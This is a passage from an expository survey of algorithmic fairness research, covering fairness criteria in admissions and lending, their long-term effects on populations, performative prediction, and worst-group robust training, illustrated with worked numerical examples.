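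Hu and Chen conclude that a stricter fairness constraint can leave both groups worse off. Their proof covers only one person crossing the decision boundary, so it shows a loss for one group and no change for the other. Both groups lose only if people in each go from yes to no without enough others going the opposite way. Hu and Chen also count the developer as one of the parties, so a stricter model can be weakly dominated even when every applicant gets the same decision as before. That is a weak objection to fairness constraints.

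Hu and Chen tested the method on the Adult data, with men and women as the groups. The constraint stopped having any effect once ε reached about 0.175. Below that value, the groups' shares of positive predictions did not move steadily in one direction as ε changed, and looser models dominated some stricter ones. This refutes the rule that the model with the smaller ε is always better, but it does not establish how often tightening the constraint would harm anyone.

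### Dominated policies in college admissions

Colleges, unlike the lender in Hu and Chen's analysis, often say that they want more than one thing. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, model a college that has a limited number of places and wants both graduates and a diverse student body. The value of admitting an applicant with characteristics x is

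u(x) = (chance of graduating if admitted) + λ × (1 if the applicant is from the under-represented group, 0 if not)

The number λ is zero or more and stands for how much someone values diversity. With λ = 0.1, the college would prefer an applicant from the under-represented group to one from outside it whose chance of graduating was up to 10 percentage points higher.

People disagree about λ, but whatever its value, the best policy is to rank applicants by u and admit them in that order until the places run out. Within each group, this means admitting the applicants who are most likely to graduate before the others. If a fairness criterion forces the college to depart from this order within a group, fewer students graduate and diversity doesn't increase. The college could have both more graduates and more diversity by following the order more closely.

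One criterion that can do this is counterfactual equalised odds. It requires a college to admit the same share of each group's applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the same share of each group's applicants who would not. For example, a college might have 104 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, with B under-represented. In each group, 50 applicants are strong and 50 are weak. Strong applicants have a 90% chance of graduating if they are in group A and a 70% chance if they are in group B. Weak applicants have a 30% chance in either group.

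| Policy | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalised odds | 43 strong, 11 weak | 50 strong | 77.0 |
| Equal opportunity only | 49 strong | 50 strong, 5 weak | 80.6 |
| No criterion | 50 strong | 50 strong, 4 weak | 81.2 |

Under counterfactual equalised odds, the college admits 70% of the future graduates in each group and 30% of the others. To meet this criterion, it rejects seven strong applicants from group A and admits eleven weak ones. Test scores separate future graduates from the rest less well in group B, so the college has to select equally poorly in group A. With no fairness criterion, it would have four more graduates and four more students from group B.

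Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that this happens "almost always", meaning for nearly every possible population of applicants, under several causal fairness criteria. The example shows roughly why. The college chooses two cut-offs, one for each group, but has to satisfy three equations, one for future graduates, one for everyone else and one for the number of places. Two cut-offs can solve three equations only by coincidence. Equal opportunity drops one of the equations, so the college can meet it without breaking the order in either group. In the table, the college gives up 0.6 of a graduate for one more student from group B, a trade that a reasonable person could want.

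Other causal criteria limit the influence of race itself. For example, a college might have to remove any effect that race has on test scores through unequal schooling. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that one prominent definition of this kind would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) finds that no Pareto-optimal policy in the admissions model meets predictive parity either.

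In this work, one policy "dominates" another if everyone who values both graduates and diversity would prefer the first, however they weigh the two. Individual applicants may still be worse off under the dominating policy. In the example, the eleven weak applicants from group A would be right to prefer counterfactual equalised odds.

With three co-authors, Corbett-Davies and Goel expanded their 2018 paper to include a case in which patients' interests do not compete. A clinic can offer a diabetes test to everyone, but the test takes time, so it is worthwhile only for patients whose risk is above a certain level, say 1.5%. If the clinic tests everyone above that level, groups with different base rates will usually have different false positive rates, as in Camp's theorem. To equalise them, the clinic must test people for whom the test isn't worthwhile or leave out people who would benefit.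 Either change makes those patients worse off and helps nobody else. This seems a stronger argument than the one about admissions, because it doesn't depend on how a college ranks its goals.

A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups, but it did not pass. Corbett-Davies and Goel would prefer policymakers to choose openly between competing goals, but the law may not allow it. In 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, which rules out a λ above zero for race. In the example, the college could still set λ to zero and fill its last four places at random from the weak applicants in both groups. It would then expect 52 students from group B and 81.2 graduates, which is better on both counts than counterfactual equalised odds.

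### How large the losses are in practice

The theorems do not measure how much worse a dominated policy is than the one that dominates it. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) measured how evening out true positive rates across groups affected accuracy in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. In each setting, an agency could help only a limited number of people and used a model to choose them. The researchers evened out the rates by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Accuracy, measured as the share of selected people who had the need in question, hardly changed.

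This is compatible with the theory because Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani equalised one rate and allowed a separate cut-off for each group. They could still select the highest-scoring people in each group first, as could the college that had to meet only equal opportunity.

Equalising rates can still make some people worse off when accuracy falls only slightly. Suppose a programme reaches 45 of the 100 people in need in group A and 15 of the 50 in group B. If it equalises the rates and still reaches 60 people, it will reach 40 in group A and 20 in group B. Accuracy is the same, but five people in group A have lost their places to five people in group B, so this is not levelling down. Whether it is an improvement depends on how much the help is worth to each of them, which accuracy does not measure.

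More recent results are mixed. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) ran eight evaluations of a Fairlearn tool that also sets separate cut-offs for each group. They covered areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The main measure was the gap between the highest and lowest group selection rates. When the tool enforced demographic parity, the gap narrowed in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where it had started above 20 percentage points, but widened in 3 of the 4 where it had started below 5 points. Two evaluations used the same law school data. If that data is counted only once, the result for large gaps is 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which evaluation is dropped.

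Measurement problems probably caused the five failures among the large gaps. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and groups this small determined the size of the gap. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 records, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 cases. The last failure disappeared when Narla chose the cut-offs using records the model had not been trained on. The failures among the small gaps were real but minor. In the worst, the gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points, and two of the three came from farm loans, where the groups were types of business. On this evidence, the tool usually narrows large gaps.

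Narla's lending results show why a smaller gap may not help borrowers. On data from Lending Club, a US loan platform, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest. After the tool set new cut-offs, the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, twice the actual default rate of 20%. A lender that rejected everyone predicted to default would turn away far more poor borrowers than before.

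Narla notes that the parity constraint may not be the only cause. The tool also chose cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to errors on people who default and people who repay, whereas the original model used a standard cut-off. Narla did not test that change separately. The same problem affects the study's losses in accuracy, which ranged from 1 to 16 percentage points on the law school data, so they do not contradict the small losses that Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani found.

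### Whether equality matters in itself

All of these arguments judge a policy by what people receive. Someone could reply that people also care about their standing relative to others, and that a government owes its citizens equal treatment even when nobody receives more as a result. Kuppler and colleagues (2021), whom Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise, see no obvious reason why some people should face a higher chance of a prediction error than others. On this view, a tool that misses the same share of cancers in both groups is better in one respect, however the developer achieved this.

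Philosophers have debated the levelling-down objection for decades. It holds that strict egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, must accept that a change can be an improvement in some respect even if it benefits nobody. Christiano and Braynen give the example of an overloaded lifeboat that will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard. Judged by equality alone, it is better to let all three drown. Most egalitarians avoid this conclusion by valuing welfare as well as equality. But they must then decide how much welfare to give up for a given gain in equality, and a criterion that only requires two rates to match doesn't specify this.

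The objection is much stronger when one group's advantage holds the other back. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of US colleges that spend far more on men's sport than on women's. Few colleges could afford to raise all their teams to the level of the best-funded men's team, so fairness may require cutting that team's budget. Jobs and university places are similar, because one person's chance depends on how the institution treats other applicants. In cancer screening, by contrast, missing a tumour in a white patient doesn't improve a Black patient's health or position in society.

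People who care about standing have their own reasons to oppose levelling down. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court allowed it to do so. Black and white residents then had equal access because neither had any public pools, but the closure showed Black residents that the city would rather have no pools than integrated ones. A hospital that made its screening worse for white patients would not send that message, though it could still cause resentment between groups and leave Black patients with the same poor screening as before.

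Levelling down can also be a temporary form of pressure. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly hold back a model's performance for a company's best-served customers until the company improved it for everyone else. This might be justified for a shopping app, but in a hospital, patients would go undiagnosed while the developer waited.

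## How decisions change the population they are made about

In an earlier example, a lender equalised its false positive rates by approving 120 extra people who would default. Defaulting usually lowers a borrower's credit score, and repaying usually raises it. The lender's decisions therefore change the population that applies to it next time, but the fairness criteria treat that population as fixed.

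In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) found that two fairness criteria, demographic parity and equal opportunity, can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the groups and the lender.

### One round of lending

Let π(x) be the share of a group with credit score x. The lender's selection policy, τ(x), is the probability that it approves someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the average change in score among the people it approves. The group's mean score then changes by

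Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where the sum runs over all scores. People whom the lender refuses add nothing to the sum, because Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average.

In their experiment, they also assume that repaying adds 75 points and defaulting removes 150. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Say group A has 100 people, and a bank gains 1 unit of profit from each repayment and loses 4 from each default:

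| Chance of repaying | People in group A | Expected change in score per loan | Bank's expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.7 | 30 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | −37.5 | −1.5 |

The bank lends to the likeliest repayers first. As it works down the list, group A's mean score changes as follows:

| Share of A who get a loan | Repay | Default | Change in A's mean score |
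|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 2 | +10.5 |
| 50% | 39 | 11 | +12.75 |
| 56% | 42 | 14 | +10.5 |
| 84% | 56 | 28 | 0 |
| 90% | 59 | 31 | −2.25 |

The outcome curve, as Liu and colleagues call it, plots the last column against the first. It rises and then falls because the bank reaches people who are less and less likely to repay. A bank that cares only about profit stops at 20%, since it loses money on anyone with less than an 80% chance of repaying. Group A would do best at 50%.

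A lending policy causes relative harm if a group does worse than it would under a profit-seeking bank, and active harm if the group's mean score falls. For a bank that lends to more than 20% of group A, relative harm starts when it lends to more than 56% of the group, and active harm starts when it lends to more than 84%.

The profit-seeking bank causes no active harm, because everyone it finds profitable can also expect a higher score. Liu and colleagues prove this for any lender whose profitable loans all raise the borrower's expected score. They think lenders usually meet this condition, since a bank loses the whole loan in a default but earns only the interest from a repayment. The condition is less plausible for a lender that charges very high interest or can seize a borrower's car. A lender that gained as much from a repayment as it lost from a default would profit from borrowers with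 a 60% chance of repaying, whose scores would fall by 15 points on average.

### What the criteria do to the group

In this example, a second group, B, makes up 90% of the population. In B, 90% of people repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5. Without a fairness criterion, the bank lends to 20% of A and 90% of B.

Under demographic parity, the lender has to lend to the same share of both groups. Beyond 50%, it loses 1.5 on each additional borrower from A and gains 0.5 on each one from B, but it gets nine borrowers from B for every one from A. It therefore lends to 90% of each group, and group A's mean score falls by 2.25 points.

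The result depends heavily on the size of the groups. If nothing else changes, the most profitable way to meet demographic parity is:

| Group A's share of the population | Share of each group who get a loan | Change in A's mean score | Change in B's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | −2.25 | +47.25 |
| 40% | 50% | +12.75 | +26.25 |
| 60% | 20% | +10.5 | +10.5 |

When group A makes up 40% of the population, demographic parity gives A the best result it can get, but group B gains much less than the 47.25 points it would gain without the criterion. When A makes up 60%, the bank meets the criterion by no longer lending to most of B, and it lends to no more people in A than before.

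Equal opportunity does slightly worse than demographic parity in the original example. The bank lends to 94% of the people in group B who would repay. To match that rate in group A, it has to lend to about 93% of the whole group, and A's mean score falls by 3.2 points. Liu and colleagues found that either criterion can cause harm in cases where the other brings improvement. They also proved that equal opportunity can avoid active harm where demographic parity causes it, for example when the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but A's is lower, and A's share of the population is within a certain range.

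Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose that 30% of a minority repay with probability 0.9 and 70% with probability 0.1, while half of the majority repay with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.7. The same bank would lend to 30% of the minority and 50% of the majority. Those loans would reach 79% of the people who would repay in the minority, but only 56% in the majority. The cheapest way for the bank to equalise the two percentages is to cut lending to the minority from 30% to 21%.

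Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with Black and white borrowers as the groups. They estimated the chances of repayment from records of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. Whether demographic parity did harm depended on how much they assumed the bank lost from a default relative to what it gained from a repayment. When the loss was four times the gain, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity changed that score by about as much as profit-seeking did, and neither lowered it. When the loss was ten times the gain, no policy lowered it.

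Fairness criteria are more likely to help a disadvantaged group when the bank underestimates how likely its members are to repay. Suppose the 30 people in the middle of group A repay with probability 0.9, but the bank still believes it is 0.7. A profit-seeking bank lends to the same 20 people as before and raises the group's mean score by 10.5 points. Under demographic parity, it still lends to 90% of the group, but the mean now rises by 11.25 points instead of falling by 2.25. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a bank that underestimates a group lends to too few of its members, which leaves more room for a fairness criterion to help. The case for demographic parity is therefore stronger where there is evidence that the scores are biased against the group.

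### Repeated decisions

A lender can predict repayment accurately and still keep a group poor. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, describe a bank that lends only to wealthy people, who can repay from other income if an investment fails. Its predictions are highly accurate, but people from poorer families never get the money to invest. Researchers have to follow the population over many rounds of decisions to see where such a policy leads.

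*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which each person is either qualified or unqualified, and may change after each decision. Approval can help people qualify next time, for example by providing money or training, but it can also reduce their motivation because they already have what they wanted.

Let α be the share of a group who are qualified. If a qualified person stays qualified with probability g₁, and an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability g₀, the share in the next round is g₁α + g₀(1 − α). It stops changing when

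α = g₀ / (1 − g₁ + g₀)

Both probabilities depend on whom the lender approves. The example below uses invented figures and fixed approval rates, whereas Zhang and colleagues let the lender adjust its cut-offs as the groups change.

| | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified person stays qualified after approval / refusal | 90% / 70% | 70% / 90% |
| Unqualified person becomes qualified after approval / refusal | 50% / 20% | 20% / 50% |
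| Long-run share qualified if the lender approves 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified | 65% | 63% |
| Long-run share qualified if it approves 90% and 40% | 73% | 58% |

More generous lending raises the share of qualified people if the leg-up effect is stronger and lowers it if lack of motivation is stronger. Zhang and colleagues prove a matching result for two fairness criteria, demographic parity and equal opportunity, assuming that equally qualified people have the same range of scores in both groups but that the groups respond differently to decisions. Both criteria narrow the long-run gap between the groups in the first case and widen it in the second. The disadvantaged group does not overtake the other under either criterion.

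If scores differ between equally qualified people in different groups, either criterion can create a gap that would not otherwise exist. In another case, the groups respond to decisions in the same way, but unqualified people in one group tend to score lower than unqualified people in the other. If the leg-up effect is stronger and the lender gains enough from qualified applicants, equal opportunity always narrows the gap, while demographic parity either narrows it or reverses which group is behind.

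Zhang and colleagues also tried their model on US credit scores for Black and white borrowers, but unlike Liu and colleagues, they simulated the later rounds. When they assumed that getting a loan makes borrowers who weren't ready for one more likely to qualify next time, demographic parity generally brought the groups' repayment rates closer together than equal opportunity did. Liu and colleagues found that demographic parity could do harm, but they assumed that a default lowers these borrowers' credit scores by 150 points. We can't tell from the credit score data which assumption is right.

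The population may also never settle. In simulations based on COMPAS data, the reoffending rate kept swinging up and down in 29% of the cases where the lack-of-motivation effect dominated. An audit could then produce different results each year even if the decision rule stayed the same.

### Simulated borrowers who stop applying

Researchers have since built more detailed simulations. In *Fairness is not Static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues used Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a set of simulation tools, because a fixed dataset does not show how a population responds to a decision. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the tools cover lending, college admission, vaccination and the monitoring of sites for incidents.

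Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, added applicants who respond to how the lender has treated people. If the lender keeps rejecting a group, its members gradually stop applying, and the lender learns less and less about them. The lender is a program that learns by trial and error to make a profit while meeting a fairness goal. The goal was equal opportunity in some runs and equal average wealth in others, and the two groups were women and men.

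Under equal opportunity, the lender met its goal early and then behaved much like one that sought only to maximize profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. Under the equal-wealth goal, nearly everyone received a loan. With one way of enforcing that goal, the lender closed the wealth gap and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit.

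However, a default costs the borrower nothing in this simulation, so a loan can never leave anyone poorer. If defaults did not lower scores in the worked example above, lending to 90% of group A would raise its mean score by 44.25 points instead of lowering it by 2.25, and the outcome curve would never turn down. The simulation gives a good reason to track who stops applying, but it cannot show that lending to nearly everyone would benefit the borrowers.

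*Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates loan applicants who can opt out, depending on how fairly they think the bank treats people. It reports trade-offs between accuracy, keeping applicants and long-term fairness that do not appear in a single round of decisions. A lender that checks its error rates only among current applicants could miss these effects, because the people it has discouraged are no longer in the data.

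### Predictions that make themselves true

Lenders usually deal with a changing population by retraining their models on recent data, which can go wrong when the models themselves caused the change. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews the theory of such cases, which Perdomo and colleagues set out in 2020. Standard machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, but in performative prediction the distribution depends on the model in use. A "distribution map" describes the data that each possible model would produce.

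A lender that charges people more when it expects them to default makes default more likely. Suppose the actual default rate is 10% plus half the rate the lender predicts. If it first predicts 10%, then 15% of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With repeated retraining, its predictions approach 20%, where the predicted and actual rates are equal.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model like this performatively stable, because the data it produces give no reason to change it, and they compare it to an echo chamber. An auditor would find the lender's prediction accurate and its score calibrated. Yet if the lender had predicted no defaults and priced its loans accordingly, only 10% of borrowers would have defaulted, so the prediction caused half of the defaults.

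A performatively optimal model is the one with the smallest error on the data that its own predictions produce. In this example, the optimal model predicts no defaults. This prediction looks less accurate than the stable model's, but its average squared error is smaller (0.10 compared with 0.16) and it is better for the borrowers.

The prediction with the smallest error can also be the worst for borrowers. If the actual default rate in the example were instead 10% plus 85% of the predicted rate, the lender would minimize its error by predicting that everyone will default. At the prices it would then charge, 95% of borrowers would default, and the squared error would be only 0.05. An accuracy test doesn't show whether a lender reduced its error by predicting people better as they are or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and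 the second steering.

They also give conditions under which repeated retraining settles down. Let ε measure how far the data shift when the model changes, β how sensitive the slope of the model's loss is to the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most that number:

distance after k rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × starting distance

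In the first lending example the ratio is 0.5, so the distance halves each time. The theorem guarantees only that the model stops changing, and the example shows that the final model may be a bad one. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. That assumption fits credit poorly, because a default stays on a person's record for years.

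### Incentives to become qualified

People may also decide whether to become qualified by looking at how an institution will treat them. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury analysed this in 1993, in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* In their model, workers choose whether to pay for training, and employers see only an imperfect test of whether they did. Training is worth its cost only if

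cost ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

where r is the value of the job, TPR is the chance that a trained worker gets it and FPR is the chance that an untrained worker does. For a job worth $10,000, an employer's standard might affect workers like this:

| Employer's standard | Trained workers hired | Untrained workers hired | Most that a worker would pay for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 10% | 1% | $900 |
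| Moderate | 70% | 20% | $5,000 |
| Very lenient | 95% | 75% | $2,000 |

If employers believe that few members of a group have trained, they set a very strict standard for that group. Training then brings little benefit, so few people train, and the employers' belief becomes accurate. Coate and Loury showed that two groups with the same abilities and the same training costs can end up in different positions for this reason alone. A model fitted to the employers' records would learn a real difference in training rates that the employers' beliefs had caused.

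Demographic parity in hiring may break the cycle by giving the disadvantaged group a reason to train. But employers can also meet it by setting a very lenient standard for that group, which Coate and Loury called patronising. More of the group's members then get jobs, but training is worth only $2,000 to them, compared with $5,000 to workers who face a moderate standard. The gap in training and the employers' low opinion of the group both persist.

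*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) uses the same condition to study people who choose whether to comply with a rule, such as a requirement to pay tax. It describes a 2020 result by Jung and colleagues in which a social goal and a formal criterion agree. If the available evidence is equally informative about both groups, the decision rule that gets the most people to comply also satisfies equalised odds. Compliance rises with the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR), so the cut-off that maximises this difference gets the most compliance from each group, even if complying is harder for one of them.

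Penn and Patty then return to the conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity when base rates differ. An institution that can influence behaviour may be able to make the base rates equal, and they prove that it always can if it is allowed to attach different rewards to the same decision for different groups.

Suppose the cost of complying averages $0 in group X and $1,000 in group Y, with a standard deviation of $1,000 in both. Without any reward, 50% of X and 16% of Y comply. In both groups, the institution gives a favourable decision to 80% of those who comply and 30% of those who don't. Because complying raises the chance of a favourable decision by 50 percentage points, the decision has to be worth $2,000 more to members of Y than to members of X for the same share of each group to comply. Both criteria then hold, but the same decision has unequal consequences for the two groups,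 which neither criterion measures.

Equal rewards are sometimes enough to satisfy both criteria, but they can reduce compliance in both groups. In another of Penn and Patty's examples, 50% of one group and 84% of the other would comply without any reward. With equal rewards, the institution can satisfy both criteria only by penalising compliance until 16% of each group comply, which gives the two groups identical confusion matrices. With a different distribution of costs, equal, positive rewards can bring both groups up to 84%.

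Penn and Patty use their proof to show what is possible and do not recommend the method. Their decision rule gives a favourable decision to half of the people who don't comply. The argument also applies only to behaviour that people can still choose, so it doesn't resolve the conflict for a score based on someone's criminal history.

### The effort needed after a refusal

A rejected loan applicant may try to qualify later, which may be harder for one group than another. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) define a rejected applicant's effort as the smallest weighted change in features such as income, debt and credit score that would lead to approval. A lender satisfies effort parity if the average effort of rejected applicants is the same in each group.

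In one experiment, models were trained on 9,195 US mortgages from 2018. Women and men had almost identical default rates and credit scores, but women had lower incomes and smaller loans. Even when the models came close to demographic parity, equalised odds or predictive parity, rejected women were further from approval than rejected men. The size of the difference was uncertain, though. On a scale where 0 means the two groups had identical distributions of the effort needed for approval and 1 means the distributions didn't overlap, the difference averaged 0.125 over five runs under demographic parity, with a standard deviation of 0.093.

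Adding a penalty for unequal effort reduced the gap by more than half, with modest changes in accuracy. A stronger version, which accounted for how changing one feature affects others, reduced the gap by over 90% but lowered accuracy more and increased the lender's expected losses.

But a smaller gap doesn't always give anyone an easier route to a loan. Suppose a lender rejects three women whose efforts are 4, 5 and 9, an average of 6, while the average for rejected men is 5. If it also rejects a woman whose effort would be only 2, the average for women falls to 5. Effort parity now holds because another woman has lost her loan. Fang and colleagues think something similar may have happened in their first experiment, where the lender's revenue fell. They suggest the model had become stricter with applicants near the cut-off.

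The measure of effort is also hard to interpret. For one rejected applicant with an income of $92,000, the researchers list five plans for getting approved, all of which require finding a co-borrower. One plan also requires about $7,000 more income and another about $99,000 more, with different changes to credit score and debt, yet their effort scores are almost the same (0.1587 and 0.1602). Few people would consider these two plans equally difficult, so the weights used in the scores need a better basis before a regulator relies on them. An applicant might also reach the cut-off without becoming any more likely to repay.

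### Evidence from real borrowers and workers

None of the studies above followed real people after a lender or an employer adopted a fairness criterion. Liu and colleagues used real scores and repayment records but assumed the changes in score. Zhang and colleagues and Palit and colleagues started from real data and simulated everything that happened next. Fang and colleagues had data only on mortgages that lenders had granted, so their "rejected" applicants were borrowers their model would have turned down.

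*FairSense* (2025), another tool for simulating long-term fairness, shows how hard such work is to check. Its developers compared their lending results with earlier analyses, including that of Liu and colleagues, but not with real lending. Agreement between two models is weak evidence if both are wrong about borrowers in the same way. The developers acknowledge that the results are only as valid as the model of the environment.

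Zhang and colleagues cite research on group lending in which training and leadership among borrowers improved repayment. This supports the leg-up effect for loans that come with help, but it doesn't show that a loan alone has the same effect.

Palit and colleagues explain why better evidence is hard to get. Credit datasets usually come from a single lending rule, so they don't show how people would have responded to a different one. To measure long-term harm directly, a lender would have to use rules it expected to hurt people, which would be unethical and could break fair-lending law.

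The harm of being refused is the omission most likely to change the conclusions. Liu and colleagues leave it out of their main model because a rejected application has only a small effect on a credit score compared with a default. They show how to include it, by adding a term for the people who don't get a loan:

Δμ = Σ π(x) [τ(x) Δ₊(x) + (1 − τ(x)) Δ₋(x)]

Here Δ₊ is the effect of getting a loan and Δ₋ the effect of being refused. In the worked example, suppose each refusal does as much harm as losing 20 points. The profit-seeking bank refuses 80 people in group A, and the group's average change goes from +10.5 to −5.5. Under demographic parity, the bank refuses only 10 people, and the average goes from −2.25 to −4.25. Profit-seeking now causes active harm, and demographic parity is the less harmful policy. The ranking reverses once a refusal does more harm than losing about 18 points.

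A loss of 18 points would be a lot for a rejected application if only the credit score mattered. But someone who can't get a loan to repair a car may lose a job, and someone refused by a bank may borrow from a more expensive lender. The credit score would reflect little of this at first, so measuring outcomes only by the score would underestimate the harm of the refusal.

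## What robustness criteria guarantee, and for whom

In some of the simulations above, borrowers stopped applying after a lender treated them badly, so the lender's data no longer included them. Any service that retrains its model on its users' data can have this problem. One of the main robustness methods began as an attempt to fix it.

### Training for the worst-served group

Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, where the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. A group that makes up 5% of users has only 5% of the weight in that average, so the model can serve it badly and still have a low average loss. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed how this problem can grow. Users who get poor predictions leave, developers train the next model on data from those who remain, and predictions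 for the shrinking group get worse. In one simulation, two groups of equal size started with similar, high accuracy. One group then lost a few users through random fluctuations, and after 500 rounds of retraining it had almost none left.

Their remedy was distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on the worst population within a set distance of the current one:

minimise over θ: max { E_Q[loss(θ)] : distance(Q, P) ≤ r }

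Here θ is the model's settings, P is the current population, and Q is any population within distance r of P. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that if a group makes up a share α of users, its average loss cannot exceed this worst case when r = (1/α − 1)². The developer therefore doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, only how small the smallest group might be. But r is 16 for a group of 20% and 361 for a group of 5%, so protecting a small group means preparing for some very unlikely populations.

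If the developer knows the groups, the objective is simpler. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimised the worst-group loss directly:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of E_g[loss(θ)]

Limiting the highest group loss also protects against changes in the mix of groups. The overall loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the highest of them, whatever the weights. The guarantee fails if the people within a group change.

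The guarantee also applies only to the training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained models to recognise hair colour in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. With ordinary training, accuracy on new photographs was 94.8% on average but 41.1% in the worst-served group. Worst-group training also gave 41.1% in that group, because both models fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, leaving no gap between groups to close. When the researchers stopped worst-group training early, before the model could memorise the photographs, accuracy in the worst-served group rose to 88.3% and the average fell to 91.8%.

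A lower loss does not guarantee a better outcome for users. Hashimoto and colleagues asked crowd workers to retype tweets with an autocomplete system, some in African-American English and some in Standard American English. They used the workers' answers to simulate how the two groups of users would change over time. With the robust method, the median satisfaction of the African-American English group rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard American English group. The workers' comments suggested that they cared more about completing slang than common words, a preference that the training loss did not reflect.

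### When an error costs more in one group

In autocomplete, a mistake costs everyone about the same few keystrokes. In medicine or lending, the same error can be a nuisance to one person and a disaster to another, and an error rate counts both as one error. Take two groups of 100 patients, and suppose that an error costs 100 in the first group, where it delays urgent treatment, and 10 in the second, where it leads to a repeat test:

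| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, first group | 10% | 25% |
| Error rate, second group | 30% | 25% |
| Worst-group error rate | 30% | 25% |
| Cost of errors, first group | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Cost of errors, second group | 300 | 250 |
| Total cost | 1,300 | 2,750 |

Worst-group training on error rates would select model Y, although its errors do more than twice as much harm. Model Y does less total harm only if an error in the second group is more than three times as harmful as one in the first.

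### The Rawlsian case for worst-group training

Someone could reply that total cost is the wrong test, because a just society should look after its worst-off members first. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people should choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be in it. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, turns this argument into a game. One player designs a world, and an adversary then decides which of its inhabitants the designer will become. If sᵢ is how well off person or group i is, the designer's best strategy is to

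maximise over possible worlds: min over i of sᵢ

This has the same form as worst-group training, with an adversary who picks the worst case.

The objective in the game uses people's welfare, but worst-group training usually uses error rates. In the example above, errors lower the average patient's welfare by 10 in the first group and 3 in the second under model X, and by 25 and 2.5 under model Y. If the patients are otherwise equally well off, a Rawlsian would choose model X, because its worst-off group loses 10 rather than 25. Worst-group training on error rates picks model Y instead. Rawls's principle would also favor model Y if an error in the second group lowered welfare by more than about 83, which is close to the loss from an error in the first group.

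Even if an error does the same harm in every group, the group with the most errors may not be the worst off, because groups start from different positions. A speech recogniser may make the most errors for well-paid professionals with an unusual accent. Reducing those errors is reasonable, but it doesn't help the worst-off people in society. The Rawlsian defence therefore holds when an error does about the same harm in every group and the group with the most errors is also the worst off. It also holds if the developer replaces the error rate with a measure of welfare that includes people's starting positions.

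Worst-group training has one advantage over the equal-rate criteria, which is that it never rewards levelling down. But it doesn't discourage it either. A model that errs on 10% of one group and 25% of the other has the same worst-group error rate as model Y, which errs on 25% of both. Cousins offers a way round this by weakening the adversary. If the adversary must give every group at least a share γ of its normal weight, the objective becomes

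γ × (average loss) + (1 − γ) × (worst-group loss)

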